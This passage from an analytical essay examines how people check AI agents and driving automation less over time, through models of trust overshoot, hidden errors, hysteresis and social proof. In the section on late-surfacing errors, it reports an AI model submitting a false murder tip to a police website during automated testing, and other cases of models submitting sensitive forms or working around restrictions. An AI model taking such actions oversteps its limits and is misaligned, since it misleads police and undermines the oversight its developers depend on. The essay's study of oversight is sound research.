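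The results for accuracy are weaker. Recruiters made the right decision in 72.3% of cases without AI, about 75.4% with the 75% AI and about 74.4% with the 85% AI. The one-percentage-point difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also counted how confident recruiters were, the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

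The figures for how often recruiters followed the AI are also hard to reconcile with those for their accuracy. If following the AI means giving the same answer, recruiters with the 75% accurate AI agreed with it only 53% of the time but were right 75.4% of the time, so they must have overruled about 95% of its mistakes. That is implausible for people who were right 72% of the time unaided, so Dell'Acqua may have measured following more strictly.

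Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes the more basic criticism that the 85% AI would have done much better alone than the recruiters did with its help, so they would have gained by following it more often. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that effort always reveals the right answer, but these recruiters often replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong decision. Collins also points out that one group read that its AI had been performing "very well" and had made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that its AI had been performing "well" and had made "some". This wording may have affected recruiters as much as the accuracy figures did. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

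A larger experiment found a smaller effect on effort. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked people online to judge whether statements were true. For some statements, participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. Seeing it reduced how often they consulted outside sources, from about 69% of judgements to 63%, and the time they spent on each judgement, from about 48 seconds to 45.

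Participants reduced their effort more when the AI was confident, as the checking rule would predict. They spent 7 seconds less when the AI put the chance that a statement was true above 75%, but only 1 second less when it put the chance between 25% and 75%. They seem to have saved effort mostly where they expected the AI to be right.

Participants made more accurate decisions with the AI (72.3%) than without it (68.9%), even though they put in less effort, because the AI's information improved accuracy more than the reduced effort lowered it. They still relied on the AI too little. When it was confident, they would have done better by accepting its answer, and Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of this mistake to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement.

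The best policy in the experiment let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones. It was 74.9% accurate, compared with 73.3% if the AI had decided every case. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026, people should still decide about 14% of cases, but their help would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. For this task, people would be right to check a better product much less.

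Judging a statement differs from supervising an agent. Participants in both experiments saw one case at a time and had to answer each one. A programmer or driver supervising an agent can turn to something else altogether, so these experiments may understate how much checking falls after delegation.

### Who makes the final decision

Whether the person or the AI makes the final decision also affects how much effort people put in. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm that can give authority over the final decision to either a worker or an AI. Whoever has that authority must choose among several projects whose value nobody knows at first. The AI learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the worker learns it with probability e, which depends on the worker's effort.

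The AI picks the project that is best for the firm, and the worker picks their own favourite. Whoever has authority uses their own information if they have it and otherwise accepts the other's recommendation. Let α be the value to the firm of the worker's favourite, as a share of the value of the firm's best project. Let β be the value to the worker of the firm's best project, as a share of the value of their favourite. In a simple version of the model, the worker's effort is

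e = 1 − βE when the worker decides

e = 1 − E when the AI decides

In both cases, a better AI reduces the worker's effort, because the worker's own findings are less likely to be needed. The reduction is larger when the AI decides, since it will ignore what the worker has found whenever it has an answer of its own. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the formulas give these results, where a payoff of 1 means that the firm always gets its best project:

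| AI's chance of success (E) | Effort if the worker decides | Effort if the AI decides | Firm's payoff if the worker decides | Firm's payoff if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

With these numbers, the firm does worse with an AI that succeeds 80% of the time than with no AI, because the loss from the worker's reduced effort outweighs the AI's help. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may prefer a less reliable AI, or may keep authority with the worker to encourage effort. Once the AI is good enough, the firm does best by letting it decide, even though the worker then makes hardly any effort.

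The figures make the AI look worse than it often would in practice, because they are calculated as if a worker without AI always finds out what the projects are worth. They also include only the firm's payoff, not the effort that the AI saves the worker. A programmer working for himself benefits from the saved effort and bears the losses, so he has less reason to regret checking less. His interests conflict with other people's when he works for an employer or when his errors harm his customers.

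For a coding agent, permission prompts leave the final decision with the user, while auto-approve gives it to the agent. The model therefore predicts that switching to auto-approve will reduce checking even if the agent is no better than before. Checking can decline with prompts too, since a user who usually agrees with the agent has little reason to examine its next request. In the model, a worker who keeps the final decision still puts in less effort as the AI improves, and effort falls faster the more the worker likes what the AI would choose (a higher β).

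## How unnoticed errors raise trust

Users who check less learn less about how often the product goes wrong. A programmer who doesn't check a bad edit may not hear about the error until later, perhaps from a customer.

A short formula gives the share of actions that the user knows went wrong:

noticed error rate = e × [v × d + (1 − v) × h]

Here e is the true error rate, and v is the share of actions that the user checks. d is the chance that a check finds an error when there is one, and h is the chance that an unchecked error surfaces later and someone traces it to the product. The part in square brackets is the detection rate, the share of all errors that the user hears about. The formula assumes that the user doesn't pick out suspicious-looking actions to check.

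Suppose that a coding agent gets 5% of its edits wrong, that a check finds 9 errors in 10, and that 1 unchecked error in 10 surfaces. The agent makes the same 50 errors in every row of this table:

| Share of edits checked | Detection rate | Errors noticed in 1,000 edits | Noticed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 45 | 4.5% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 25 | 2.5% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 13 | 1.3% |
| 0% | 0.10 | 5 | 0.5% |

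When a programmer goes from checking every edit to checking one in five, the share of the agent's edits that he notices are wrong falls from 4.5% to 1.3%. It would fall by the same amount if he kept checking every edit and the agent improved until only 1.4% of its edits were wrong.

The size of this effect depends on the gap between d and h. If 8 in 10 unchecked errors surfaced, the noticed rate would be 4% even with no checking. Crashes usually surface by themselves but security holes often don't, so a user who rarely checks an agent's code can judge fairly accurately how often it crashes while greatly overestimating how secure it is.

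### Errors that surface late

Some errors surface only after the user already relies on the product, and others surface without anyone knowing their source. Both happened with a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form as if it might have information about a case.

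The tip arose in the developer's own work, not in a customer's product. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other similar cases, in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions, and rates their real-world impact as minimal.

The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The site had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the staff who vet tips. That limited the harm, but it also gave nobody outside Anthropic a reason to ask who had sent it. The police called the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

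Once Anthropic knew, it shut down the automated testing process responsible, and it has since turned off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it is confident of catching such behaviour. For the ten weeks before Anthropic acted, the tip had no effect on how much freedom the model had. This single case doesn't show how common such delays are, or whether anyone's trust rose in the meantime.

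Delays in noticing errors distort the record further when use is growing. Suppose unchecked errors take ten weeks to surface and a team doubles the number of edits it hands to its agent every ten weeks. The errors that surface this week come from a week when the agent made half as many edits. If the team divides them by this week's edits, the noticed rate with no checking looks like 0.25% instead of 0.5%.

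### Who is misled

A user who knows what share of errors they detect can correct the distortion by dividing the observed error rate by that share. If they check one edit in five, 1.3% divided by 0.26 gives 5%, the true rate. Checking less then only makes the estimate less precise, because the user finds fewer errors to count. Over 1,000 edits, chance would typically put the estimate off by about 0.7 percentage points with full checking, 1.4 points with one check in five, and 2.2 points with no checking.

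In practice few users could do this, because they would need to know h, and they can't count errors that never surface. Suppose the programmer thinks that half of all unchecked errors surface when only a tenth do. If he checks all of the agent's work, this mistake doesn't affect his estimate of its error rate. If he checks a fifth of the work, he estimates the rate at about 2.2%, and if he checks none, at 1%.

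He would get a better estimate by ignoring the unchecked edits and counting errors per check. If he checks one edit in five, he makes 200 checks and finds 9 errors, a rate of 4.5%, which is close to the true rate. This requires choosing the edits at random. If he checks mostly the edits that worry him, he will probably find a higher error rate than the agent's overall rate.

A user who assumes an edit is correct unless they notice an error will estimate the error rate by dividing the errors they noticed by all the edits made. That gives 1.3% when they check one edit in five and 0.5% when they check none. A 40-cent check that could catch a $20 error is worth its cost only when the error rate is above roughly 2%, so the user sees no reason to check. This is trust overshoot, and it results from accurately remembering everything they have seen, which leaves out the errors they missed.

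Psychologists' studies of a similar problem may show which of these users is more like real people. The problem is called selective feedback, and it arises when people learn the outcomes of only some of their choices. In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), Fetchenhauer and Dunning showed participants short videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one in a game played for money. Participants underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Those who learned the outcome regardless of their choice became less cynical than those who learned it only when they chose to trust.

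Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) argue in *Constructivist Coding* that people use what they already believe about a task to fill in the outcomes they don't see. This did not hurt performance in their experiment, but in the trust game it would have kept people cynical, since they could assume that everyone they turned down would have cheated them.

When a user has delegated a job, filling in unseen results with expected ones should raise trust. The programmer expects any given edit to be fine, even if he thinks that 1 in 20 is wrong. If he remembers each unchecked edit as turning out the way he expected, he remembers only successes. This is an extrapolation, because neither experiment involved a product acting for its user. Even without feedback, participants in the experiment on consistently wrong AI assistants also rated good and bad advisers somewhat differently, which is some evidence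 that people are not wholly fooled.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Ahana Biswas, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much optimism could matter. It simulated 400 users who could solve each task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or verify it. Verifying an answer revealed how good it was, while accepting it unchecked gave weaker evidence that leaned towards optimism. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in a poor AI ended at 0.497 when users verified its answers and 0.534 when they didn't.

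The assumption about optimism determines the direction of that result, so the simulation is not evidence that real users behave this way. The gap is also small, partly because the simulated users gave unchecked answers less weight. When they also learned from one another's experiences, their trust levels moved closer together, but average overreliance stayed about the same.

### Learned carelessness and its brake

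In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey model how complacency grows and how it is corrected. How prone someone is to complacency depends on the person, the product and the situation. Two feedback loops then change it. In one, called learned carelessness, each check skipped without consequences makes the next one easier to skip. In the other, the person notices a failure and becomes less complacent.

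Learned carelessness can grow even if the user never forms a wrong belief about the error rate. A driver who looks at her phone for five seconds gets to read a message and usually comes to no harm, which reinforces the habit, though she might still say that the car makes mistakes. Unnoticed errors therefore make the product's record look better and also remove the bad consequences that would have discouraged the user from looking away.

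Parasuraman and Manzey wrote that the relative strength of the two loops still needed study. Manzey and colleagues compared them in the second experiment of their 2012 paper, where 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system. An aid diagnosed faults and repaired them once the student agreed. It gave some students 5 correct diagnoses and others 20, and then a wrong one. Half of the students also got a wrong diagnosis at the very start.

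Failures affected trust much more than successes did. Among the students who saw 20 correct diagnoses, those with no early failure trusted the aid more and more over the first three half-hour blocks. An early failure caused trust to drop sharply, and the drop was still visible after five correct diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues estimate that about 20 correct diagnoses were needed to make up for that one failure.

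The early failure also made students check more, and they kept doing so even as their trust recovered. Students who had seen it opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, so they skipped about a third as many. At the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

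Manzey and colleagues conclude that both loops were at work. Their trust results support this, but their behaviour results support only the braking loop. Students without an early failure came to trust the aid more, yet their checking did not fall significantly over two hours. A longer run of successes also did not make them more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Of the 22 students who had seen 5 correct diagnoses and no failure, 6 followed it, compared with 3 of the 22 who had seen 20. If learned carelessness had been strong, more of the second group should have followed it.

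The experiment might have missed it for several reasons. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had warned participants that the aid was imperfect and told them always to cross-check, according to *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report on the same students. Two hours is also a short time compared with months of commuting or coding. And in the paper's first experiment, with 56 other students, participants did check less over time, but they mostly dropped readings that were useful without being necessary, which looks more like learning the job than carelessness.

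A more basic limit is that the simulation made errors hard to miss. If a student accepted a wrong diagnosis, the repair failed and the warning light stayed red. In the formula, h was close to 1, so students who skipped a check would normally still have learned of the mistake. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to errors they notice, and we can learn little from it about what happens when errors stay hidden.

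### How well visible errors correct trust

A visible error can lower a user's trust past the calibrated level, into undertrust. In *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether to bet on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when it was the better forecaster. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

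Newer evidence on AI that handles language tasks suggests that people react less strongly to errors. Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues changed their beliefs about half as fast as Bayes' rule required. That figure averages responses to right and wrong answers, so mistakes may still have changed beliefs more than successes did. Participants also learned of every error, unlike users of agents.

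Which pattern holds for agents matters a good deal. If users react sharply, noticing a few errors may be enough to make them start checking the agent's work again. But if they adjust their trust only half as fast as they should, a user who notices only a quarter of the errors will underreact even to those.

When users do notice an error, they may lose trust only in the function that failed. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey), 24 participants used a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced missed alarms, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms became less complacent about alarms but were no more careful about the diagnoses. When the system later gave a wrong diagnosis, 75% of the participants followed it, according to Manzey and colleagues.

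By the same logic, a programmer who catches his agent deleting the wrong file may start reading every delete command but go on trusting its database changes. That can be sensible if the errors have separate causes. If they share one, such as a tendency to misread instructions, he should trust the database changes less too. But people don't always judge each function separately. Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs about an AI's accuracy carried over between unrelated tasks, and they cite earlier work in which one bad algorithm made people less willing to use others. Perhaps opinions about an AI carry over between tasks more easily than habits of checking it do.

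However sharply errors lower a user's trust, they do so only when he notices them, and he notices fewer when he checks less. With the figures used earlier, a programmer who checks every edit notices an error about once in 22 edits. If he checks one edit in five, he notices one in about 77, and if he checks none, one in about 200. Suppose his trust took 20 good edits to recover, as in the life-support simulation. If he checked every edit, he would notice the next error at about the time his trust recovered from the last one. If he checked none, his trust would be fully restored for about nine-tenths of the time.

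A user could in principle make up for hidden errors by overreacting to the visible ones. To arrive at the true error rate of 5%, the programmer would have to count each error he notices as about four if he checks the agent's work one time in five, and as ten if he never checks. But a user who always reacts equally strongly will estimate the error rate correctly at only one level of checking, and will still trust the agent more whenever he checks it less.

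## Where the loop settles: stable states, overshoot and tipping

How much a user checks affects which errors he notices, and those errors affect how much he checks next. The loop settles when the errors he notices give him no reason to check more or less. He can then keep the same habit for a long time, even if another would serve him much better.

### Two habits that confirm themselves

Suppose a programmer checks every edit while he notices errors in more than 2% of them, and checks none while he notices errors in fewer than 2%. As before, the agent gets 5% of its edits wrong, checking catches 9 in 10 errors, and 1 in 10 unchecked errors surfaces later.

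If he starts by checking everything, he notices errors in 4.5% of the edits and keeps checking. If he starts by checking nothing, he notices errors in 0.5% and sees no reason to begin. If each check costs $0.40 and each missed error costs $20, 1,000 edits cost him $500 in the first case ($400 for the checks and $100 for the 5 errors they miss) and $1,000 in the second.

The rule works well as long as the user keeps checking, because the error rate he notices is then the rate a check would catch, and he checks exactly when it is worth the effort. Once he stops, he notices only the errors that surface without a check, so he can no longer rely on the rule to decide when to check.

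Economists call such a state a self-confirming equilibrium. People do what seems best given their beliefs, which may be wrong, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs. The programmer's belief that 0.5% of the edits are wrong is one such belief. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) traces the idea to work by Battigalli in 1987 and by Fudenberg and Levine in 1993, and notes that less informative feedback lets more wrong beliefs survive.

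In an extreme case, feedback stops altogether. *Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games* (Battigalli, Panebianco and Pin, 2018) models people who learn nothing while they are inactive. Anyone who decides to be inactive never gets a reason to reconsider, so the number of inactive people can only grow. The programmer who has stopped checking still gets a little feedback, because a few errors reach him.

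### How an easy month can have lasting effects

A temporary improvement can move the programmer from one habit to the other for good. Suppose that the agent spends a month on easy tasks and then returns to harder ones:

| Agent's true error rate | Programmer's current habit | Error rate he notices | What he does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Checks everything | 4.5% | Keeps checking |
| 2% | Checks everything | 1.8% | Stops |
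| 2% | Checks nothing | 0.2% | Still checks nothing |
| 5% | Checks nothing | 0.5% | Still checks nothing |
| 19% | Checks nothing | 1.9% | Still checks nothing |
| 21% | Checks nothing | 2.1% | Starts checking again |

He is right to stop checking when the error rate falls to 2%, since checking 1,000 edits would then cost him $440 in total and not checking costs $400. His mistake is that he later fails to notice the tasks getting harder. Without outside help, such as a colleague who reviews his code, he starts checking again only when the agent gets more than 20% of its edits wrong. Just below that point, not checking costs him nearly $4,000 per 1,000 edits, while checking would cost about $800.

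In general, let t be the rate of noticed errors at which he switches habits, d again the chance that a check finds an error, and h the chance that an unchecked error surfaces. Once he is checking everything, he continues while the true error rate is above t/d, and once he is checking nothing, he continues while it is below t/h. With t at 2%, those limits are 2.2% and 20%. Between them, either habit can persist, so his habit depends on his history as well as on the agent. This effect is called hysteresis.

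The upper limit depends heavily on how many errors surface. If 8 in 10 unchecked errors surfaced, he would resume checking once the true rate passed 2.5%, so his history would hardly matter. If only 1 in 100 surfaced, he would never resume, because he would see an error rate of only 1% even if the agent got every edit wrong. Users should therefore recover from checking too little much more easily when the errors cause crashes, which are usually noticed, than when they create security holes, which can stay hidden.

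Chance also tends to keep the programmer in the worse habit of not checking. Suppose the true error rate stays at 5% and he judges the agent on each batch of 100 edits, checking the next batch only if he noticed at least 3 errors. After each batch, he has a 17% chance of stopping if he was checking, but only a 1.4% chance of starting again if he wasn't. On average he would check about 600 edits, then leave about 7,100 unchecked. More than 90% of the agent's work would go unchecked, although checking would have been worthwhile throughout. Judging the agent on its last 1,000 edits would protect him, since he would very rarely notice 20 or fewer errors in that many checked edits.

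### When the response is gradual

The two stable habits depend on the programmer switching sharply between them. Suppose instead that he checks in proportion to the errors he notices: a quarter of the edits if he notices a rate of 1.5%, half at 3%, and all of them at 6% or more. The true error rate is again 5%, and he adjusts after each round of work:

| Round | Share checked, if he starts with everything | Error rate he notices | Share checked, if he starts with nothing | Error rate he notices |
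|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 4.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 75% | 3.5% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 58% | 2.8% | 14% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 47% | 2.4% | 18% | 1.2% |
| In the long run | 25% | 1.5% | 25% | 1.5% |

Both starting points now lead to the same state, and an easy month would have no lasting effect. But the programmer still trusts the agent too much. He notices an error rate of 1.5% when the true rate is 5%, and he pays about $875 per 1,000 edits when checking everything would cost $500. So trust can overshoot without two stable states or a sudden collapse in checking.

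The loop can have two stable states only if it amplifies small changes somewhere. In this example, checking an extra 25% of the edits raises the noticed rate by one percentage point. If a one-point rise in the noticed rate always leads the programmer to check less than an extra 25%, each adjustment is smaller than the last and he settles into a single state. A sharp switch at 2% breaks this condition.

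There is little evidence on which pattern is more realistic. In Gao and Lee's data, operators usually spent a whole trial under either automatic or manual control, but they were choosing whether to delegate, not how much to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search for an error, where continuing the search gets harder to justify the longer it goes on. In this model, the user's best choice is to spend no time checking when they believe the error rate is below a threshold, and gradually more time as the believed rate rises above it.

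Lijo then tested the model on an AI reviewer that checked figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. The reviewer checked more when told that the error rate was higher, but it switched between checking nothing and checking everything near the error rate at which checking became worthwhile. Human users may behave differently. A team rule that someone must review every change is also all-or-nothing, but one person's attention probably varies more smoothly.

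### When users copy one another

A user can also stop checking because colleagues have stopped. Ahana Biswas's simulation of 400 users includes this influence. Each user does 100 tasks, one after another. The AI's answer to a task can be correct (worth 1), partly correct (worth ½) or wrong (worth 0), and the AI is correct less often on harder tasks.

For each task, users compare what they expect from three options:

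- **Solve alone:** the user's own chance of success, minus the effort.
- **Accept unchecked:** trust, which is the score the user expects the AI's answer to earn, minus a small cost of using the AI.
- **Verify:** the score the user expects after improving a partly correct answer or catching a wrong one, minus the cost of using the AI and of checking.

Users usually pick the option with the highest value. A number θ, which Biswas calls decisiveness, sets how strongly they favour it. At θ = 10, the value in most of the simulations, a user is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an option as another worth 0.1 less.

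After each task, users update their beliefs about the AI, and only verifying shows them how good an answer really was.

Social proof, the tendency to treat what others do as a sign of what is acceptable, is modelled as a bonus for accepting the AI's output without checking it. The bonus is s × π, where s is the strength of social proof and π is the share of a user's neighbours in the network who accepted without checking on the previous task, with influential neighbours counting for more. If s is 0.3 and all the neighbours accepted without checking, the user's odds of accepting rather than verifying are about 20 times what they would be without the bonus. The bonus does not change what users believe about the AI, so social proof can reduce checking before trust rises.

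### The tipping condition

To find out when copying could cause a sudden collapse, Biswas reduces the choice to two options, accepting unchecked and being careful. Let c be the advantage of being careful when nobody else accepts unchecked. The share of users who accept unchecked, u, then settles where

u = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ × (s × u − c)))

The equation comes from *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (Brock and Durlauf, 2001), which showed that strong enough pressure to conform can give a population more than one stable pattern of behaviour. Here there can be two stable shares only if θ × s is greater than 4, for a reason similar to the condition on gradual checking. If one more user in 100 accepts unchecked, at most θ × s / 4 others in 100 follow. Copying can keep spreading only if that number is above 1; otherwise it dies out.

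The population can have two stable states only if decisiveness times social proof is above 4 and c, the advantage of care, lies within a certain interval. If care has a very large advantage, nearly everyone is careful whatever the others do, and if it has very little, nearly everyone accepts unchecked. With θ = 10 and s = 0.6, the interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.34. At c = 0.3, the population can settle with either 7% or 93% of users accepting unchecked.

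As with the programmer, a temporary change could then have lasting effects. If c fell from 0.3 to 0.25, perhaps because a deadline left less time for checking, a careful population would tip into accepting output without checking it. Returning c to 0.3 would not make the population careful again, because c would have to rise above 0.34.

### What the simulation shows

The full simulation behaves less dramatically. When Biswas raised the strength of social proof from 0 to 0.6, with a poor AI and hard tasks, the share of choices in which users verified the AI's answer fell from 0.29 to 0.002, and overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52. The overreliance score counts each wrong answer accepted unchecked as 1 and each partly correct answer accepted unchecked as ½, averaged over all choices.

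Verification declined smoothly. Biswas started some runs with trusting users and others with distrustful ones, and both settled in the same state at every strength of social proof, even with θ at 30, which puts θ × s as high as 18. Biswas attributes this to differences between users, chance in their choices, and changes in the advantage of care as they learn, all of which smooth out the tipping point. Real teams have these features too, so a slow decline in checking may be more likely than a sudden one, and harder to notice.

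The outcome also depends on how users influence one another. When users learned from each other's experiences with the AI, even very trusting users with many connections had little effect on the rest. If they copied each other's opinions instead, well-connected careful users lowered the population's average trust from 0.530 to 0.455 and overreliance from 0.299 to 0.272, while well-connected trusting users raised average trust only slightly, to 0.549.

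Biswas then compared three ways to restore checking, starting from a population with a poor AI, hard tasks and social proof at 0.3:

| Condition | Share of choices verified | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Users see when others verify, which encourages them to do the same | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Social proof for accepting unchecked cut to 60% of its strength | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Cost of checking cut by three-quarters | 0.12 | 0.24 |

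Regret is the value users lose by not making the best available choice. Biswas concludes that changing what users see others do works better than making checks easier, because easier checks leave the social pressure in place.

The comparison supports that conclusion less than it seems to, because the interventions differ in strength. Visible verification adds up to 1.0 to the value of verifying, more than three times the largest bonus for accepting without checking. Weaker versions of it brought only a partial recovery. Damping social proof lowers the value of accepting by at most 0.12, and making checking easier raises the value of verifying by about 0.11 on a typical hard task. These two interventions, which are similar in strength, had similar effects on verification.

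Regret may also make easier checking look worse than it is. When checking takes less effort, the best available choice improves, so users can fall further short of it even though they are better off than before. Visible verification encourages checking regardless of how good the AI is. If the AI rarely made mistakes, a population that verified everything would waste much of its effort.

Biswas presents the model as a way to study mechanisms, not as a forecast. Its users are simulated, its network and the AI's quality are fixed, and Biswas did not fit it to data from real workplaces. The model shows that social proof could be enough to stop people from checking the AI, but it doesn't measure how strong social proof is among real programmers or drivers.

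If the AI's quality can change in response to users, the loop may not settle. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who decide how often to monitor developers, and developers who decide whether to pay for safety. When penalties for unsafe products were weak, developers kept their products safe if monitoring was cheap. If it was expensive, they made unsafe products, which users abandoned. At a cost in between, the population cycled. Users stopped monitoring once products were safe, developers then stopped paying for safety, and users started monitoring again.

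### How to recognise overshoot in practice

To test whether a real user's trust has overshot, a researcher needs to compare the error rate the user believes in with the rate a careful audit finds on the same tasks. For example, the researcher could ask a programmer how many of his agent's last 1,000 database changes contained an error. An auditor would then examine a random sample of those changes. Lijo recommends a blind audit, which here means the auditor should not know what the programmer guessed or which changes he had checked.

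Suppose the programmer guesses an error rate of 0.5% and the auditor finds 10 errors in 200 changes. The audited rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4% to 9%. This is good evidence of overshoot, because his guess is too low and he would have reason to check if he knew the true rate. But a guess of 3% would fall inside the interval, and even if it were too low, it would be high enough to justify checking, so the mistake would do him no harm.

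The audit must cover the same tasks as the programmer's estimate, because reliability varies between tasks. A programmer who estimates a 1% error rate may be thinking of routine edits, and an audit of his database changes would not show that estimate to be wrong. The auditor must also check more thoroughly than the programmer does, because running only the same tests would miss the same errors.

Confirming that an agent is safe to leave unchecked takes more work than many users are likely to put in. By the formula Lijo uses, a user needs about 3/t audited results without a single error to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below t. A 2% threshold requires 149 error-free edits. Even an agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass this test only about 22% of the time. A larger sample that allows a few errors would pass good agents more often.

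Overshoot, or trusting a product too much, does more harm than an equally large error in the other direction. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average and missing one wastes 10 hours. A user who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per task up front, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. A user who believes they are ten times more common loses about 7 minutes. These figures apply when the true error rate is above about 8.5%.

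The test with the AI reviewer had a similar result. When the reviewer had the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs.

Few studies compare belief with performance on the same tasks. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) come close in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*. They gave 23 students and staff at a German university four mathematical problems and asked those who used ChatGPT whether they thought their solutions were correct. On the hardest problem, 47.8% of the answers were correct, and participants' belief that they were correct was 34.6 percentage points higher. However, the accuracy figure appears to include people who did not use ChatGPT, and participants were judging their finished answers,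 not the AI's reliability.

Simpler measures can mislead. A trust rating of 4 out of 5 cannot be compared with an error rate, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measurement methods, notes that users may report high trust in a system only because it agrees with them. Counting the errors that users accept can mislead too. In Biswas's example, an AI's answers are correct 80% of the time, partly correct 10% and wrong 10%. If accepting them unchecked is the best choice, a user with perfectly calibrated trust still gets an overreliance score of 0.15.

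Rising delegation alone cannot show overshoot either. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who know exactly how good the AI is and still change their behaviour abruptly. In its main example, a worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If she uses the AI unchecked, she loses 1.4 units of value through extra failures. If doing the task herself takes effort worth 1.3 units, she does all of it by hand. If the effort rises to 1.5 units and she is too poor at spotting the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile, she delegates everything and checks nothing. Her employer then gets more failures, even though she has not overestimated the AI.

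## What studies of driving automation show

Researchers can study how drivers check automation more easily than how most users check AI products, because a camera in the car can record whether a driver is holding a phone or has let go of the wheel. There are also many drivers to study.

### How many cars have it, and how much drivers use it

More than half of the new models on sale in 2023 offered partial driving automation as a standard or optional feature, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. But the National Safety Council cites an estimate that by 2027 only 19% of registered American vehicles will have both lane centring and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and following distance.

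The figures on who pays for these systems, and how far they drive with them, come from the carmakers that promote the systems. Tesla's main system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name, though it works on city streets as well as motorways. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports 1.48 million active subscriptions, up from 0.95 million a year earlier. This includes owners who paid upfront but not those on free trials. *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展* (刘, 2026) reports 1.74 million by the end of September. That is about 17% of all the cars Tesla has delivered, compared with 12% a year before. Among new cars in North America, the share is now over 75%.

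Paying for a system is not the same as using it. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier that supports the company's request for approval in Europe, lists the miles that its North American customers drove with FSD and by hand. They give a rough idea of FSD's share:

| Type of road | FSD's share of miles, 2024 | FSD's share of miles, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 2.9% | 9.5% |
| Other main roads | 1.9% | 7.4% |
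| Busier town streets | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| Small local streets | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| All roads | 2.0% | 7.1% |

FSD's share of miles more than tripled in a year, and it grew fastest on the smallest streets. Tesla attributes the shift away from motorways to a major software release at the end of 2024, so drivers may have let FSD do more of the driving because it had become more capable. The shares are also imprecise, because the dossier counts FSD miles only in cars with Tesla's newer computer but manual miles in older cars too. As newer cars join the fleet, FSD's share can rise even if no owner uses it more.

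GM (2026) reports that nearly 750,000 cars in North America have Super Cruise, its hands-free driving system. More than half of users switch it on at least once a week, and nearly 85% at least once a month. They drove almost half a billion miles with it in a year, or roughly 800 miles per car. For a car that covers 12,000 miles a year, that would be about 7% of its driving. GM also gives an average of 24 minutes hands-free per trip, but dividing its total of 7.1 million hours by its 28.7 million trips gives 15 minutes.

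Mixon (2026) reports in *BlueCruise Usage Skyrockets 88% as F-150 Drivers Lead the Hands-Free Charge* that Ford's American customers drove 88% more hands-free miles in 2025 than in 2024, on 50% more trips. Since Ford (2025) counted 140 million miles and nearly 12 million trips for 2024, the average hands-free distance per trip rose from about 12 miles to 15. But the number of cars with the system also grew by about 70%, so most of the extra miles probably came from extra cars. Extra cars probably also explain most of the growth at GM, where daily users grew by about 80% and cars by about 70%.

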